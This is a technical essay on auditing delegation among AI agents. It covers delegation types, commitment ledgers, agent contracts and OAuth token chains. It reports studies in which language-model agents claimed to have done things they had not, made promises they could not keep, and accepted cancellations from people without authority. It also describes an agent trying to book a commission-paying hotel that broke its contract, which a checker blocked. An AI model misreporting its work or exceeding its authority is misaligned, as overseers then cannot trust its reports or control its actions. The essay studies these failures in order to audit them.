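They describe two kinds of delegation. In the first, B can refuse. A relies on B to act, thinks it possible that B will, and intends to tell B that A is relying on it and that it now has permission. A must have the authority to give that permission, and B must not have had it before. Their example is a car owner who asks a mechanic to repair the car. The second kind is closer to an order. A tells B that it is now obliged to act. A must have the authority to impose the obligation, and B must not already have been under it. The example is a company president who sends an employee to a meeting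 with journalists.

This view is easier for an auditor to apply, because a message is a dated event in the trace, whereas a belief has to be inferred. The distinction between requests and orders also matters for subagents. A subagent that starts with a task and cannot decline it is more like the employee than the mechanic, so starting work is poor evidence that it judged itself able to finish.

But the conditions are hard to apply to software. D probably had permission to read the company's accounts before P asked for the figures, so P's message would not count as a request-based delegation. The formal definitions also require A to send a message and intend B to understand it, but they don't require B to receive it, so a task sent to an agent that had already crashed would count as delegated. Falcone and Castelfranchi's broader definition is safer for an audit, because an auditor who looked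 only for messages would miss every weak delegation.

### How much the handover left open

Requests vary in how much they settle in advance. Falcone and Castelfranchi call delegation closed when A specifies the task completely and expects B only to carry out the steps. Delegation is open when A gives B an abstract action or just a result, and B has to find a method and sometimes choose among several. The timing can be open too. "Update the rates if necessary" leaves D to decide when an update is necessary, whereas "update the rates if they are more than a day old" gives D a rule to apply.

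Openness is often unavoidable. P cannot predict on Monday which bank connection will be down on Friday, so it has to leave some decisions to D.

Falcone and Castelfranchi define open and closed delegation from each agent's point of view, and the two views can differ. P might think "the figures" fully specifies the task because the company produces only one cash report, while D sees a choice of accounts, dates and sources. The auditor should therefore classify the handover twice, once from P's records and once from D's.

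*A Logic of Delegation* (Norman and Reed, 2009) provides a notation that distinguishes handing over an action from handing over a result. In a simplified version, S(D, figures) means that D is responsible for a result, here that the figures are ready. T(D, query) means that D is responsible for an action, here running the query, but D need not perform it in person. A third form specifies who must perform the action.

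| P's request to D | Notation | What the wording leaves to D |
|---|---|---|
| "Make sure we have this week's figures" | S(D, figures) | The method, and whether to involve B |
| "See to it that someone runs the accounts query" | T(D, query) | Whether D or B runs the query |
| "Run the accounts query yourself" | T(D, query by D) | Neither of these |

Ordinary requests seldom make clear which of the last two rows applies. "Run the accounts query" could mean either, so D may pass the work to B in good faith when P wanted D to do it itself.

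The notation cannot record a failed task, because under Norman and Reed's rules S(D, figures) is true only if the figures are ready. An auditor who uses the notation needs to record separately whether the result came about.

### Who checks the work

Falcone and Castelfranchi use "checking" to mean verifying that an action has taken place and had the results that matter. The delegator can check the work itself, leave the checking to the delegatee, give it to a third agent, or go without it. The choice is often implicit in the agents' roles or past dealings. If P's request does not mention checking, P may reasonably assume that D will check the figures while D reasonably assumes that P will, so nobody checks them.

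In weak delegation, A cannot leave the checking to B, because B does not know that A is relying on it. The testing agent may check its own work, but only against its own standards. If the coding agent needs the tests to cover a particular feature, it must confirm that they do or have another agent confirm it.

Falcone and Castelfranchi treat openness and checking together as measures of the delegatee's autonomy. B has more autonomy when A specifies less of the task, leaves B more decisions, or gives up more of the checking. An auditor should record openness and checking separately, since B may be freer in practice with a detailed instruction whose results nobody checks than with a vague one whose results A inspects every hour.

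Castelfranchi and Falcone observe that a delegator who trusts a delegatee too much picks an incompetent one, checks too little, or leaves open decisions that the delegatee cannot handle. They find that a delegator who trusts too little passes over good partners, wastes time on checks, and writes rules so detailed that the delegatee cannot use what it knows. Auditors can easily miss this second kind of mistake, because long instructions and a full set of checks look like good practice.

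### When the delegatee does something else

An agent may take on a different task from the one it was delegated. *Redefining User Expectations* (2023), a study of a museum robot, lists seven levels of help based on Falcone and Castelfranchi's theory. To illustrate them, suppose P asks W to summarise the week's cash position by filling in last week's template.

| Level of help | What the delegatee does | What W might do |
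|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly the delegated task | Fills in the template with this week's figures |
| Sub help | Only part of the task | Fills in the section on euro accounts and stops |
| Over help | The task and something more, without changing the plan | Fills in the template and adds a list of payments due next week |
| Critical help | Achieves the result by a changed method | Drops the template and writes a clearer summary |
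| Critical sub help | Achieves part of the result by a changed method | Writes a new summary of the euro accounts only |
| Critical over help | Achieves the result and more by a changed method | Writes a new summary and adds the payments due |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest that the delegator had not considered, in place of the task | Writes no summary and warns the user that an account is about to be overdrawn |

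Any level of help other than literal help can cause conflict, even when both agents mean well. In *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor*, Falcone and Castelfranchi set aside conflicts caused by misunderstandings or self-interest. The remaining conflicts come from the delegatee's intelligence and initiative, or from a poor request.

Suppose the company's bank balance includes a customer payment of €2 million that the bank may reverse. D leaves the payment out so that the report doesn't overstate the company's cash. P also knows about the problem and deducts €2 million from D's total. The reported cash is now €2 million too low. D understood the request, and both agents made sensible judgements. The error arose because D changed one part of the plan without telling P, which was responsible for the next part.

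In their 1999 paper, Falcone and Castelfranchi call this a lack of coordination. A delegator may also object because it doubts that the delegatee's new method will work or because the delegatee has exceeded its role. For example, a finance department may not want a writing agent to issue overdraft warnings, even accurate ones. To find such cases, the auditor should compare the request with the delegatee's plan, tool calls and final answer.

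The museum study shows that people can like the result of such initiative and still dislike the initiative. Its 84 participants, visitors to a museum in Rome, asked a humanoid robot for a virtual tour of works from a period of art that they chose. When the robot gave literal help, it selected the most relevant works from that period. When it gave critical help, it could include works from other periods and considered how crowded the simulated rooms were. *Redefining User Expectations* reports that visitors were more satisfied with the tour when the robot exercised more autonomy, but less satisfied with the robot. The researchers had expected both to improve. People at the start of a delegation chain may well react as the visitors did, though software agents may not. An auditor should not take satisfaction with a report as approval of how the agents produced it.

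### What the 2026 account adds

Tomašev and colleagues define "intelligent delegation" as a sequence of decisions about who should do a task, together with a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. Their definition also includes clear roles and boundaries, clear intent, and ways for the parties to establish trust. This is close to Castelfranchi's institutional notion of delegation, in which the delegator also empowers the delegatee and passes on a duty.

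This definition of good delegation is a useful checklist for strict handovers. It is less useful for deciding whether any delegation took place, since the coding agent's reliance on the nightly tests would fail almost every part of it. Tomašev and colleagues also normally have in mind tasks more complex than those a simple subroutine would handle. D's software reading R's file is a routine operation of that simple kind, so an auditor who started from their definition could miss the link.

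Tomašev and colleagues describe each delegation along seven main axes. Two of these are whether the delegator and the delegatee are human or AI. The others are the characteristics of the task, how finely the request divides it up (granularity), the delegatee's autonomy, the monitoring, and whether delegation runs in both directions. Granularity and autonomy largely overlap with the distinction between open and closed delegation. For monitoring, Falcone and Castelfranchi consider who checks, and Tomašev and colleagues also consider whether checks happen continuously, at intervals, or in response to particular events.

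The larger addition is a set of eleven task characteristics, which help the auditor decide which handovers deserve most attention. Three are especially useful:

- **Verifiability** is how easily someone can check the result. An automatic check may be enough for a mathematical proof, whereas open-ended research needs either a trusted delegatee or expensive oversight.
- **Reversibility** is how far someone can undo the effects. A draft email is easy to discard, but a financial trade may be permanent.
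- **Contextuality** is how much background information the delegatee needs, and how sensitive it is. D cannot report the company's cash without access to its accounts, so a careless handover to B could expose them.

The other eight are complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints and subjectivity.

Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a delegatee may be too literal, a danger that the levels of help could obscure. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on human organisations, where it means the range of instructions that people carry out without critical thought. For current AI systems, they say, safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone, and a model complies with whatever falls inside. A tendency to please may also make the model reluctant to challenge a request. A more capable delegator can make matters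 worse by overestimating the delegatee and giving it a task that is too hard.

In a long chain, small changes of meaning can then pass from agent to agent unquestioned. Suppose the user wants to know how much cash is available for salaries. P asks D for "total cash", and D asks B to "add up all the balances". B includes a deposit that the company cannot withdraw for a year. Each agent gave literal help, and each request looks like a reasonable version of the one before, but the answer is wrong. An auditor who compares only neighbouring requests may miss the error, so auditors also need to compare the last task in a chain with the user's original request. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents learn to recognise ambiguous requests and question them, or ask a human to confirm.

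### Classifying the cash report

Suppose the trace shows that P and W each confirmed their task but D started work without replying, and no standing rule determines whether D had accepted. B was not needed this week.

| Link | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| User and P | Strict, open | P accepted and chose how to produce the report |
| P and D | Request without confirmed acceptance, open | D began work, which suggests acceptance but does not show what D thought it had accepted |
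| P and W | Strict, fairly closed | W accepted, and P supplied the figures and a template |
| D and B | No delegation this week | D knew that B could help but did not decide to rely on it |
| D and R | Unnoticed dependence | D has no beliefs about R |
| D and S | Unnoticed dependence | D has no beliefs about S |

The type of link between D and B can change from one week to the next. If D passes work to B and B accepts, the link becomes a strict delegation, so the auditor should classify individual runs as well as the whole system.

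The next table gives the evidence for each type. The last column lists the failure to look for first, which may not be the most frequent.

| Type of handover | Record it leaves | How an auditor recognises it | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed dependence (no handover) | File reads, service calls and software settings | The map shows a need, but the dependent agent's instructions, plans and notes never mention the supplier | The supplier changes something, and nobody connects the change with the error that follows |
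| Weak delegation | A plan or note that counts on another agent's action, with no message to that agent | The plan uses a result that none of its own steps produces | The delegatee stops or changes its work without warning |
| Mild delegation | An action that changes what the other agent sees or has reason to do, with no agreement | The delegator's plan gives the other agent's response as the purpose of the action | The delegatee responds differently from what the delegator expected |
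| Request without confirmed acceptance | A message in one direction, perhaps followed by work | The auditor finds no reply or standing rule that settles what the delegatee accepted | The delegator waits for work that the delegatee never took on, or took on in a different form |
| Strict delegation, closed | A detailed request and an acceptance | The delegatee's tool calls match the steps in the request | The delegatee follows the steps after they have stopped serving their purpose |
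| Strict delegation, open | A request for a result, an acceptance and the delegatee's own plan | The delegatee chose a method that the request did not specify | The method, or some extra help, conflicts with another part of the plan |

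## Recording what each agent owes to another

P asked D for the week's figures, and D started work without replying. If the figures never arrive, the auditor has to decide whether D broke a promise or merely disappointed P. For that, the auditor needs not only a classification of the handover but also a record of who owes what to whom, on what conditions, and what has happened to each obligation since. Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, and several co-authors have developed a detailed theory of how to keep such a record.

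### What a commitment contains

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p), which means that agent x, the debtor, is committed to agent y, the creditor, to bring about condition p. G, the context group, is the organisation or community whose rules apply and which settles their disputes. In the cash report, D is the debtor, P is the creditor, the finance department is the context group, and the condition is that P has the week's figures.

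Whether a commitment's condition holds depends on the facts, whatever the agents believe. In Singh's example, making the sky green is a different commitment from making it appear green to the creditor. An auditor can likewise ask whether D promised correct figures or only figures that P would accept. A plausible error breaks the first promise but satisfies the second.

Castelfranchi held that debtor and creditor must both know of a commitment, but Singh drops this requirement. On Singh's view, a professor who offers a student a research post by letter is committed once the letter is mailed, even before the student reads it. If the letter is lost, the professor may escape the commitment, but only because nobody else knows about it. Anyone who found the letter could prove that the commitment existed. So a promise in D's outbox is evidence of a commitment even if P never processed it.

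A commitment can also arise without a reply. In some groups, an agent's role obliges it to do what other members ask, so a request alone creates the commitment. If the finance department has a rule that D must meet every request from P unless D refuses, D owed P the figures as soon as P asked. The auditor should look for such a rule in D's instructions and in any written description of its role.

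Most promises are conditional, and the later notation, C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), includes the condition as the antecedent. If the antecedent comes true, the debtor owes the creditor the consequent. *Service-Oriented Computing* (Singh, 2019), a set of teaching slides, gives the example of a buyer who commits to pay if the goods arrive. The commitment binds only the debtor. *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2019) points out that a merchant who commits to providing a coffee for $9 has not obtained anyone's commitment to buy one.

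### How a commitment changes

The 1999 paper defines six operations.

| Operation | Effect | Who can perform it |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Brings the commitment into force | The debtor, often by making a promise or taking on a role |
| Discharge | Satisfies the commitment | Nobody by announcement alone, since the condition has to come true |
| Cancel | Revokes the commitment | The debtor, within the group's rules |
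| Release | Frees the debtor, with neither success nor failure | The creditor or the group |
| Delegate | Puts another agent in the debtor's place | The new debtor or the group |
| Assign | Puts another agent in the creditor's place | The present creditor, if authorised, or the group |

Suppose D promises P at 07:30 to deliver the figures by 09:00 if P asks by 08:00. The commitment starts as conditional. If P asks in time, it becomes detached, which means D owes the figures outright. Its next state depends on what each agent does and when. The states below follow the life cycle of Telang and colleagues.

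| What happens after D's promise | Final state |
|---|---|
| P asks at 07:50, and the figures arrive at 08:40 | Satisfied |
| The figures arrive at 07:45, before P has asked | Satisfied |
| P has not asked by 08:00 | Expired |
| D cancels at 07:40, before P has asked | Terminated |
| P asks at 07:50 and releases D at 08:10 | Terminated |
| P asks at 07:50, and D cancels at 08:10 | Violated |
| P asks at 07:50, and no figures arrive by 09:00 | Violated |

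A debtor can also suspend a commitment and reactivate it later, so an auditor who finds an old, inactive commitment should check whether anyone suspended it.

The deadlines determine when a commitment is violated. At 08:30, "P has the figures by 09:00" is false but may still come true. Once 09:00 passes without figures, it can no longer come true, and the commitment is violated. Figures that arrive at 09:10 may be useful to P, but the commitment remains violated.

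### When the debtor passes its commitment on

The most important question in a delegation chain is what happens to D's commitment when D gives the work to B. In 1999, Singh defined delegation as shifting the role of debtor to another agent in the same group, so the first debtor drops out. The 2019 slides also put the new agent in the debtor's place, but Singh adds that the first debtor "remains ultimately responsible (in our work)". Chopra and Singh had already defined this second rule precisely in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (2009), where the old commitment stays in force and the new debtor creates a matching one towards the same creditor.

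Suppose P asks at 07:50 and D passes the work to B at 08:20. Under either rule, D's message alone does not make B a debtor, because B has to accept the commitment. Suppose B accepts it at 08:25 by telling P that it will deliver, but nothing arrives.

| Time | Event | If the debtor's role moves | If the first debtor stays responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:30 | D makes its promise | D to P: conditional | D to P: conditional |
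| 07:50 | P asks for the figures | D to P: detached | D to P: detached |
| 08:20 | D asks B to take over | D to P: detached | D to P: detached |
| 08:25 | B tells P that it will deliver | D to P: ended; B to P: detached | D to P: detached; B to P: detached |
| 09:00 | The deadline passes | B to P: violated | D to P: violated; B to P: violated |

B's commitment skips the conditional state because P has already asked. If B had never sent its 08:25 message, D alone would have broken a commitment under either rule. An auditor should therefore look for that message before deciding which rule applies.

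Under the first rule, P has a claim only against B, an agent it did not choose, and under the 1999 definition the creditor has no say in the transfer. D could clear all its debts by passing them to an agent that accepts everything. The auditor has to establish when each transfer happened and find evidence that the new debtor accepted it, because one missing acceptance changes who was in default.

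Under the second rule, the auditor can start from the original promise and work down the chain, and D has a reason to check on B. If B delivers, the figures satisfy both commitments, because a commitment is met no matter who brings about its condition. The drawback is that one failure produces many violations. If a commitment passes through four handovers and the figures never arrive, five agents are in default over the same missing file. The auditor should report this as one failure with five debtors.

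If the group has no stated rule, the second is the safer default. Chopra and Singh treat giving up responsibility as an extra step, in which the delegator also sends the creditor a cancellation. In the example, even a cancellation would not clear D, because the commitment is already detached and cancelling a detached commitment violates it, so D would need a release from P.

Many handovers between software agents fit neither rule. If D tells B "send me the figures by 08:50" and B agrees, B owes the figures to D and may have no information about P. D has subcontracted the task, and its own commitment to P is unchanged. If the figures don't arrive, B is in default to D at 08:50 and D is in default to P at 09:00. The auditor can tell a subcontract from a transfer by checking whom B addressed when it accepted.

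D might also tell P that "B will send you the figures". Telang and colleagues note that no agent can commit another, so this does not bind B. At most it is D's promise that B will deliver. The 2019 slides contain a more careful version, in which a seller commits that once the buyer pays, the shipper will become committed to the buyer to deliver the goods.

### When messages cross

Two honest agents can disagree about whether a commitment exists. Suppose D cancels its promise just before 07:50, while P's request is on its way. P's log accurately shows the request first, so P concludes that D owes it the figures. D's log, also accurate, shows the cancellation first, so D concludes that it owes nothing. Chopra and Singh describe the same problem using the example of a bookseller who withdraws a $12 offer while the customer's payment is in transit.

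They call two agents aligned if, whenever the creditor concludes that the debtor owes it something, the debtor concludes the same. The opposite mismatch, in which a debtor thinks it owes something that the creditor does not expect, counts as harmless. One way to keep agents aligned is to make each change wait for the other side's acknowledgement, but then a debtor would need the creditor's approval just to cancel. Chopra and Singh instead propose five principles:

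- **Priority.** The agents agree in advance whether a cancellation or a request wins if the two cross. If the request wins, D must recreate its commitment, now without the condition. If the cancellation wins, P must send D a release.
- **Notification.** A creditor that learns that the antecedent has come true tells the debtor, and a debtor that learns that the consequent has come true tells the creditor.
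- **Novel creation.** Repeating an offer has no effect if the same commitment, or a stronger one, has held before. To make the same offer again, the sender gives it a new identifier.
- **Complete erasure.** Cancelling or releasing a commitment also removes every weaker version of it. It has no effect while a strictly stronger commitment is in force.
- **Accommodation.** If a rejection arrives before the offer it refers to, the recipient treats the offer as already made and rejected, so the late offer changes nothing.

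Chopra and Singh prove that agents which follow these principles stay aligned, provided that no message is lost and messages from one agent to another arrive in order. The comparison applies only once every message has arrived and every required notification has gone out. The proof does not cover a problem that can occur in agents built on language models, where an agent receives a cancellation and then loses it when older text drops out of its context.

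The principles do not stop cheating either. If requests take priority, P could read D's cancellation, send a request anyway and pretend that the messages crossed. An auditor can check for this by comparing the times when P received the cancellation and sent the request, as long as both times come from the same clock. In this example, an auditor would find a violation from P's log alone but not from D's alone, so the audit needs both logs and the priority rule.

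### Finding broken commitments in a log

A busy system may create thousands of commitments a day, too many for anyone to trace by hand. Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Cupid*, present a language for describing commitments so that a database can find the broken ones. In slightly simplified form, D's promise would look like this:

```
commitment CashFigures D to P
create     Promise
detach     Request [, 08:00]
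discharge  Figures [, 09:00]
```

Promise, Request and Figures are types of event in the log, each with a time stamp, and the brackets contain the deadlines. Cupid turns the description into database queries. A commitment is violated if the log contains the events that create and detach it but no event that discharges it by the deadline. It is expired if the log contains the event that creates it but none that detaches it in time. On the morning in question, the query would find a request at 07:50 and no figures before 09:00, and return D's commitment as violated.

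Cupid computes these states from the events each time and does not store them, so the auditor can check what D owed at 08:30 last Tuesday as easily as what it owes now.

Descriptions can refer to one another. In one example, a merchant commits to ship goods within five days of payment, and a second commitment requires the merchant to refund 110% of the payment within nine days if it violates the first. Similarly, D could owe P a warning by 09:15 whenever it misses the 09:00 deadline.

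A query can return no violations because the records make them impossible to detect. A promise to send the figures "as soon as possible" has no deadline, so no log could show it as violated. Missing identifiers cause a less obvious problem. In Chopra and Singh's example, if payment records do not specify which order each payment is for, the query cannot match payments to orders and always returns nothing. An auditor who finds no violations should check that the commitments have deadlines and that the records contain the identifiers the query needs.

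The 2015 version leaves out cancellation and release, which Chopra and Singh describe as simple to add. It also runs on a single agent's database, so its results reflect that agent's view of any messages that crossed in transit. A Figures event is evidence that a message arrived, but not that its contents were right. The auditor can add conditions to the query, such as a matching date or currency, but only for details that the log records.

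### Contracts for language-model agents

Several papers from 2026 propose contracts for agents built on language models. Tomašev and colleagues would let an agent delegate a task only if the result can be verified precisely, an approach they call "contract-first decomposition". If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to check, the agent keeps splitting the task until each part can be checked by an available method, such as an automated test or a formal proof.

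"Write a clear summary of the week's cash position" fails this test. P could split off two parts that a script can check: every number in the text matches D's figures, and the text mentions every account below its minimum balance. That leaves clarity, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that highly subjective tasks typically need a person's judgement. Splitting is also risky because every part can pass its check while the whole fails. In the earlier example of the deposit that the company could not withdraw, B's correct addition would have passed an arithmetic test.

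Tomašev and colleagues also want each contract to pair its requirements with a way to verify them and with automatic penalties. The terms should protect the delegatee too, for instance by providing compensation if the delegator cancels. A contract can name a backup agent that takes over if the first agent misses a checkpoint. For D and B, that clause could also state whether D remains a debtor after the switch.

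*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) adds limits on resources and running time. Its main rule for chains is that the budgets an agent hands out must together fit within what remains of its own. If D may use 100,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and has already used 40,000, it cannot promise 35,000 each to two subagents. Ye and Tan report no breaches of this rule in their delegation tests. An auditor can check the rule by addition, which makes it one of the easier terms to put in a contract.

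All of these contracts still rely on somebody noticing a breach or reacting to it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) aims to make breaches impossible. Before each tool call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the call keeps to the contract. A separate program, the Airlock, checks the proof and blocks the call if the proof fails. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip and may book only hotels rated at least 7. When it tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. Asking again returns the same recorded rating, so the agent still can't book the hotel.

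Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the limits hold even if the agent is malicious, given assumptions about the Airlock and the tools. But the guarantee covers only what the agent must never do, not whether it completes the task. If the agent fails to arrange the trip by the deadline, the Airlock ends the contract and returns the €300 it was holding as payment, but the family still has no trip. A similar contract could stop D from sending account data to the wrong recipient, but could not ensure that the figures are ready by 09:00. The current version also handles only one agent under one contract, so it does not yet cover a chain.

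### Who may cancel a promise

Under the 1999 rules, only the creditor or the group can release a debtor. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models respect this. In a simulated company chat, an assistant promised a team member that it would do something once a condition was met, such as book a room when the agenda was final. Later, either the team member, a colleague with no say in the promise, a manager or a bot cancelled the request.

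Models made opposite errors in handling cancellations. With no stated cancellation policy, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, still carried out the task in 69% of runs after the creditor had directly cancelled it. Two larger models rarely did that, but they abandoned the task when an unauthorised colleague told them to, in 89% of runs for Qwen3.8-27B and 83% for OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol.

Wei and colleagues then had five of the six models keep a ledger of their promises. Four almost entirely stopped carrying out cancelled tasks. But without a rule on who may cancel, the models recorded unauthorised cancellations as valid in 42% to 85% of runs. Adding a one-paragraph rule cut this to 0% for gpt-6-luna and 1% for Qwen3.8-27B, though Llama-3.1-8B still made the mistake in 68% of runs.

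An auditor should therefore treat an agent's own ledger as a list of claims to check. For every promise marked "released", the auditor needs to find the message that released it and check that the sender was the creditor or had authority from the creditor or the group. The creditors in this experiment were people with scripted lines, so error rates between software agents could differ.

### Does "I will do it" bind anyone?

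A language model's promise is sometimes just text, with nothing that can turn it into action. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that answer "I'll remind you tomorrow" although they have no scheduler and will not run again until the user writes. It tested models on 293 requests of this kind. With no tools and no information about when they would run, four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of responses, either by promising something impossible (37.2%) or by claiming to have done something they had not (8.7%). The automatic checker was somewhat too strict, but the failure rate was still at least 31.5% after a generous correction. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which also acted as the judge, failed in 4.4% of responses.

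Promises that an agent has no means to keep are easy to catch, because the auditor can compare the agent's words with its tools and schedule at the moment it makes the promise. For example, D cannot keep a promise to deliver figures by 09:00 if nothing will start it again before noon. If the agent has the right tool, the auditor should check that the agent used it. In Tang and colleagues' tests, open models with a scheduler still made about 8% of their promises without the necessary call, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details.

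The objection is harder to answer for promises that an agent could keep. Ciliberto and colleagues observe that the law does not generally treat an AI agent as a legal person liable for a breach, and that a legal duty alone would not give the agent a reason to care. D cannot pay damages, and shame will not make it more careful in future.

This is a good reason not to rely on promises as a safeguard. It is a weaker reason not to record them, since a commitment also fixes what should have happened and by when, and the auditor can compare that with the trace whether or not anyone can punish D. The people or companies behind an agent may still be liable, so each entry should include the agent's operator. An entry for D's promise might look like this:

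| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Debtor and operator | D, run by the finance systems team |
| Creditor | P |
| Context group | Finance department |
| Condition | P asks by 08:00 |
| Promised result | P has this week's closing balances by 09:00 |
| Evidence | D's message at 07:30 and P's request at 07:50 |
| Could D do it when it promised? | Yes: it had access to the accounts and was due to run at 08:00 |
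| Changes | B took on the same commitment at 08:25; P did not release D |
| State at 09:00 | Violated |

### The missing entry for R

R has promised D nothing, so even a complete register would omit D's reliance on R. The auditor should therefore compare the register with the dependence map. Any link on the map with no matching entry in the register is a need that nobody has agreed to meet. The register may also contain entries with no matching link, like the French price list, and these may be debts that the creditor could release.

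A promise from R to D would protect D, but not the next agent that starts reading R's file without telling anyone. Singh's context group can avoid this problem, because an agent can owe a commitment to the whole group. If the company required every agent that maintains a shared file to announce layout changes a week ahead, R would owe that notice to the company. D's operators could then prepare for the change even though R had no record of D.

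## Tracing who authorised each step

A register of promises can show that B agreed to deliver the figures, but not that B was allowed to look at the company's accounts. An agent can also hold permissions that it never promised to use. Auditors therefore need a separate record of authority, meaning the permissions an agent holds to use data, tools or money for a task. This record should trace each action back to a person who could permit it.

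Many systems lose that trail at the first step. Services often log an agent's action exactly as if the user had taken it, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards. If P, D and B all use the finance user's login, the accounts database will show the user reading the balances three times.

### Acting for the user or as the user

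Programs usually prove their permissions with a token, a piece of data that a service checks before acting on a request. An authorisation server issues the token and normally signs it so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. Much of the web uses OAuth for this, a framework that lets users give a program limited access without sharing their passwords. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), a standard also known as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another that suits the next step.

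The standard separates impersonation from delegation. If P impersonates the user, its token names only the user, so the database cannot distinguish P from the user. If P acts by delegation, the token names the user in a field called "sub" (subject) and P in a field called "act" (actor). According to Jones, a program that submits only the user's token can get only an impersonation token. To get a delegation token, it must also submit a token for the actor. Even then, the server may issue a token that doesn't name both, so the auditor has to check the token the server issued.

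A name in the "act" field is useful only if it identifies one agent. Many systems infer the agent from the identifier under which its software is registered, but *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that one registration can cover several agents. If D and B are parts of the same product, that identifier will not distinguish them. Under this draft proposal, each token would give the agent's own name, the organisation whose naming scheme it belongs to and, preferably, a label for the type of agent, such as an AI agent or an ordinary service. That version of the draft expired in November 2026.

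### The tokens behind the cash report

Suppose the user signs in and asks for the cash report at 07:45. P asks D for the figures at 07:50, and D brings in B at 08:20. If each agent exchanges tokens properly, the authorisation server issues three tokens.

| Issued | Subject | Current actor | Earlier actors | Permission | Expires | Further handovers allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07:45 | User | P | None | Read all balances, write the report | 10:00 | 2 |
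| 07:50 | User | D | P | Read all balances | 09:00 | 1 |
| 08:20 | User | B | D, P | Read euro balances | 08:50 | 0 |

RFC 8693 has no field for the last column, which comes from newer schemes. Slightly simplified, the rest of B's token looks like this:

```
{ "sub":   "user",
  "scope": "read-euro-balances",
  "exp":   "08:50",
  "act":   { "sub": "B",
             "act": { "sub": "D",
                      "act": { "sub": "P" } } } }
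```

The actors are nested, with the earliest innermost and the current one outermost, so the auditor reads outwards from P to D to B. The subject is the user throughout.

These nested records are weaker evidence than they look. The standard requires a service to base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. The database therefore considers the user and B. If the company had suspended D at 08:15, this rule would not make the database refuse B. McGuinness adds that copying earlier actors into a new token does not mean the server has authenticated them. The auditor should ask for the server's own record of each exchange rather than rely on the last token alone.

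The number of entries can also differ from the number of handovers. If D exchanges its own token a second time, perhaps to narrow it for another database, D may appear twice in a row although no handover took place. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving or validating the path over several exchanges. The draft defines six ways to do so, some of which disclose only part of the path, so a short list of actors may be part of a longer chain.

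### Narrower at every handover

Listing the agents in a chain does not limit their permissions. RFC 8693 allows a new token to carry fewer permissions than the old one and recommends limits on scope and lifetime, but does not require each token to be narrower than the last.

The stricter rule that agent systems need is that a handover may narrow permissions but never widen them. Engineers call this attenuation. An exact version appears in the work of Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, a program that checks agents' actions from outside the language model. Each grant specifies who holds it, for what purpose, which kinds of data and operations it covers, where the data may go and how many more handovers it allows (its depth). An agent may create a "child" grant from its own "parent" grant only if all of these hold:

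- purpose(child) is the same as purpose(parent) or a part of it
- data(child) ⊆ data(parent)
- operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent)
- destinations(child) ⊆ destinations(parent)
- depth(child) < depth(parent)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. Because depth must fall with each delegation, every chain ends. D has a depth of 1, so it can give B a depth of 0, and B cannot involve anyone else.

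Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, adds a list of forbidden combinations, such as reading confidential files and then emailing someone outside the company. When an agent's inherited permissions S₁ meet the permissions S₂ that belong to its role, the result is

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

where R is the resources the agent may touch, A the types of action, D the classes of data and X the forbidden combinations. The agent keeps only the permissions that appear on both sides (∩), but every prohibition from either side (∪).

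A chain can obey all these rules and still give agents far more permissions than they need. D could pass B every permission D has except the right to delegate further. Muruaga proves that the damage an agent could do never grows from one handover to the next, but it may stay the same along the whole chain. The auditor therefore has to check whether B needed its permissions, as well as whether D had them to give.

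An agent can narrow a token in two ways. It can ask the authorisation server for a weaker one, which takes time but leaves a central record. It can also make the weaker token itself, using a format such as Macaroons or Biscuits, but then the server may have no record of it. Two drafts apply the second approach to agents. In *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, Niyikiza (2026) describes tokens that list the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may use. In *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, Asor (2026) aims to let any service confirm, without contacting a server, that no agent in the chain holds more authority than the one before it.

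Withdrawing permission is harder than narrowing it. Suppose the user cancels the report at 08:30 and the server revokes P's token. RFC 8693 creates no lasting link between an old token and the new one, so B's token may keep working until 08:50 unless the company has built a way to pass on the cancellation. DelegateGuard avoids this by checking every ancestor of a grant at each action, so B's next attempt would fail. For tokens that agents make themselves, South calls the problem largely unsolved and suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a token, which caps the harm if a cancellation arrives late. In a July draft, *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, Sweeney (2026) proposes combining immediate revocation down the chain with logs that reveal tampering.

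### What kind of permission the user gave

"The user authorised it" can mean several things. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, distinguish six types of delegation.

| Type | What it allows | In the cash report |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything the delegator may do | P could also approve payments, if the user can |
| Scoped | Some actions or resources only | D may read balances and nothing else |
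| Conditional | Use only while a condition holds | D may read balances only from the company network |
| Depth-bounded | A fixed number of further handovers | D may involve B, but B may involve nobody |
| Temporal | Use within a set period | B's permission ends at 08:50 |
| Group | Use only if several people approve | Two managers must agree before any agent opens the payroll |

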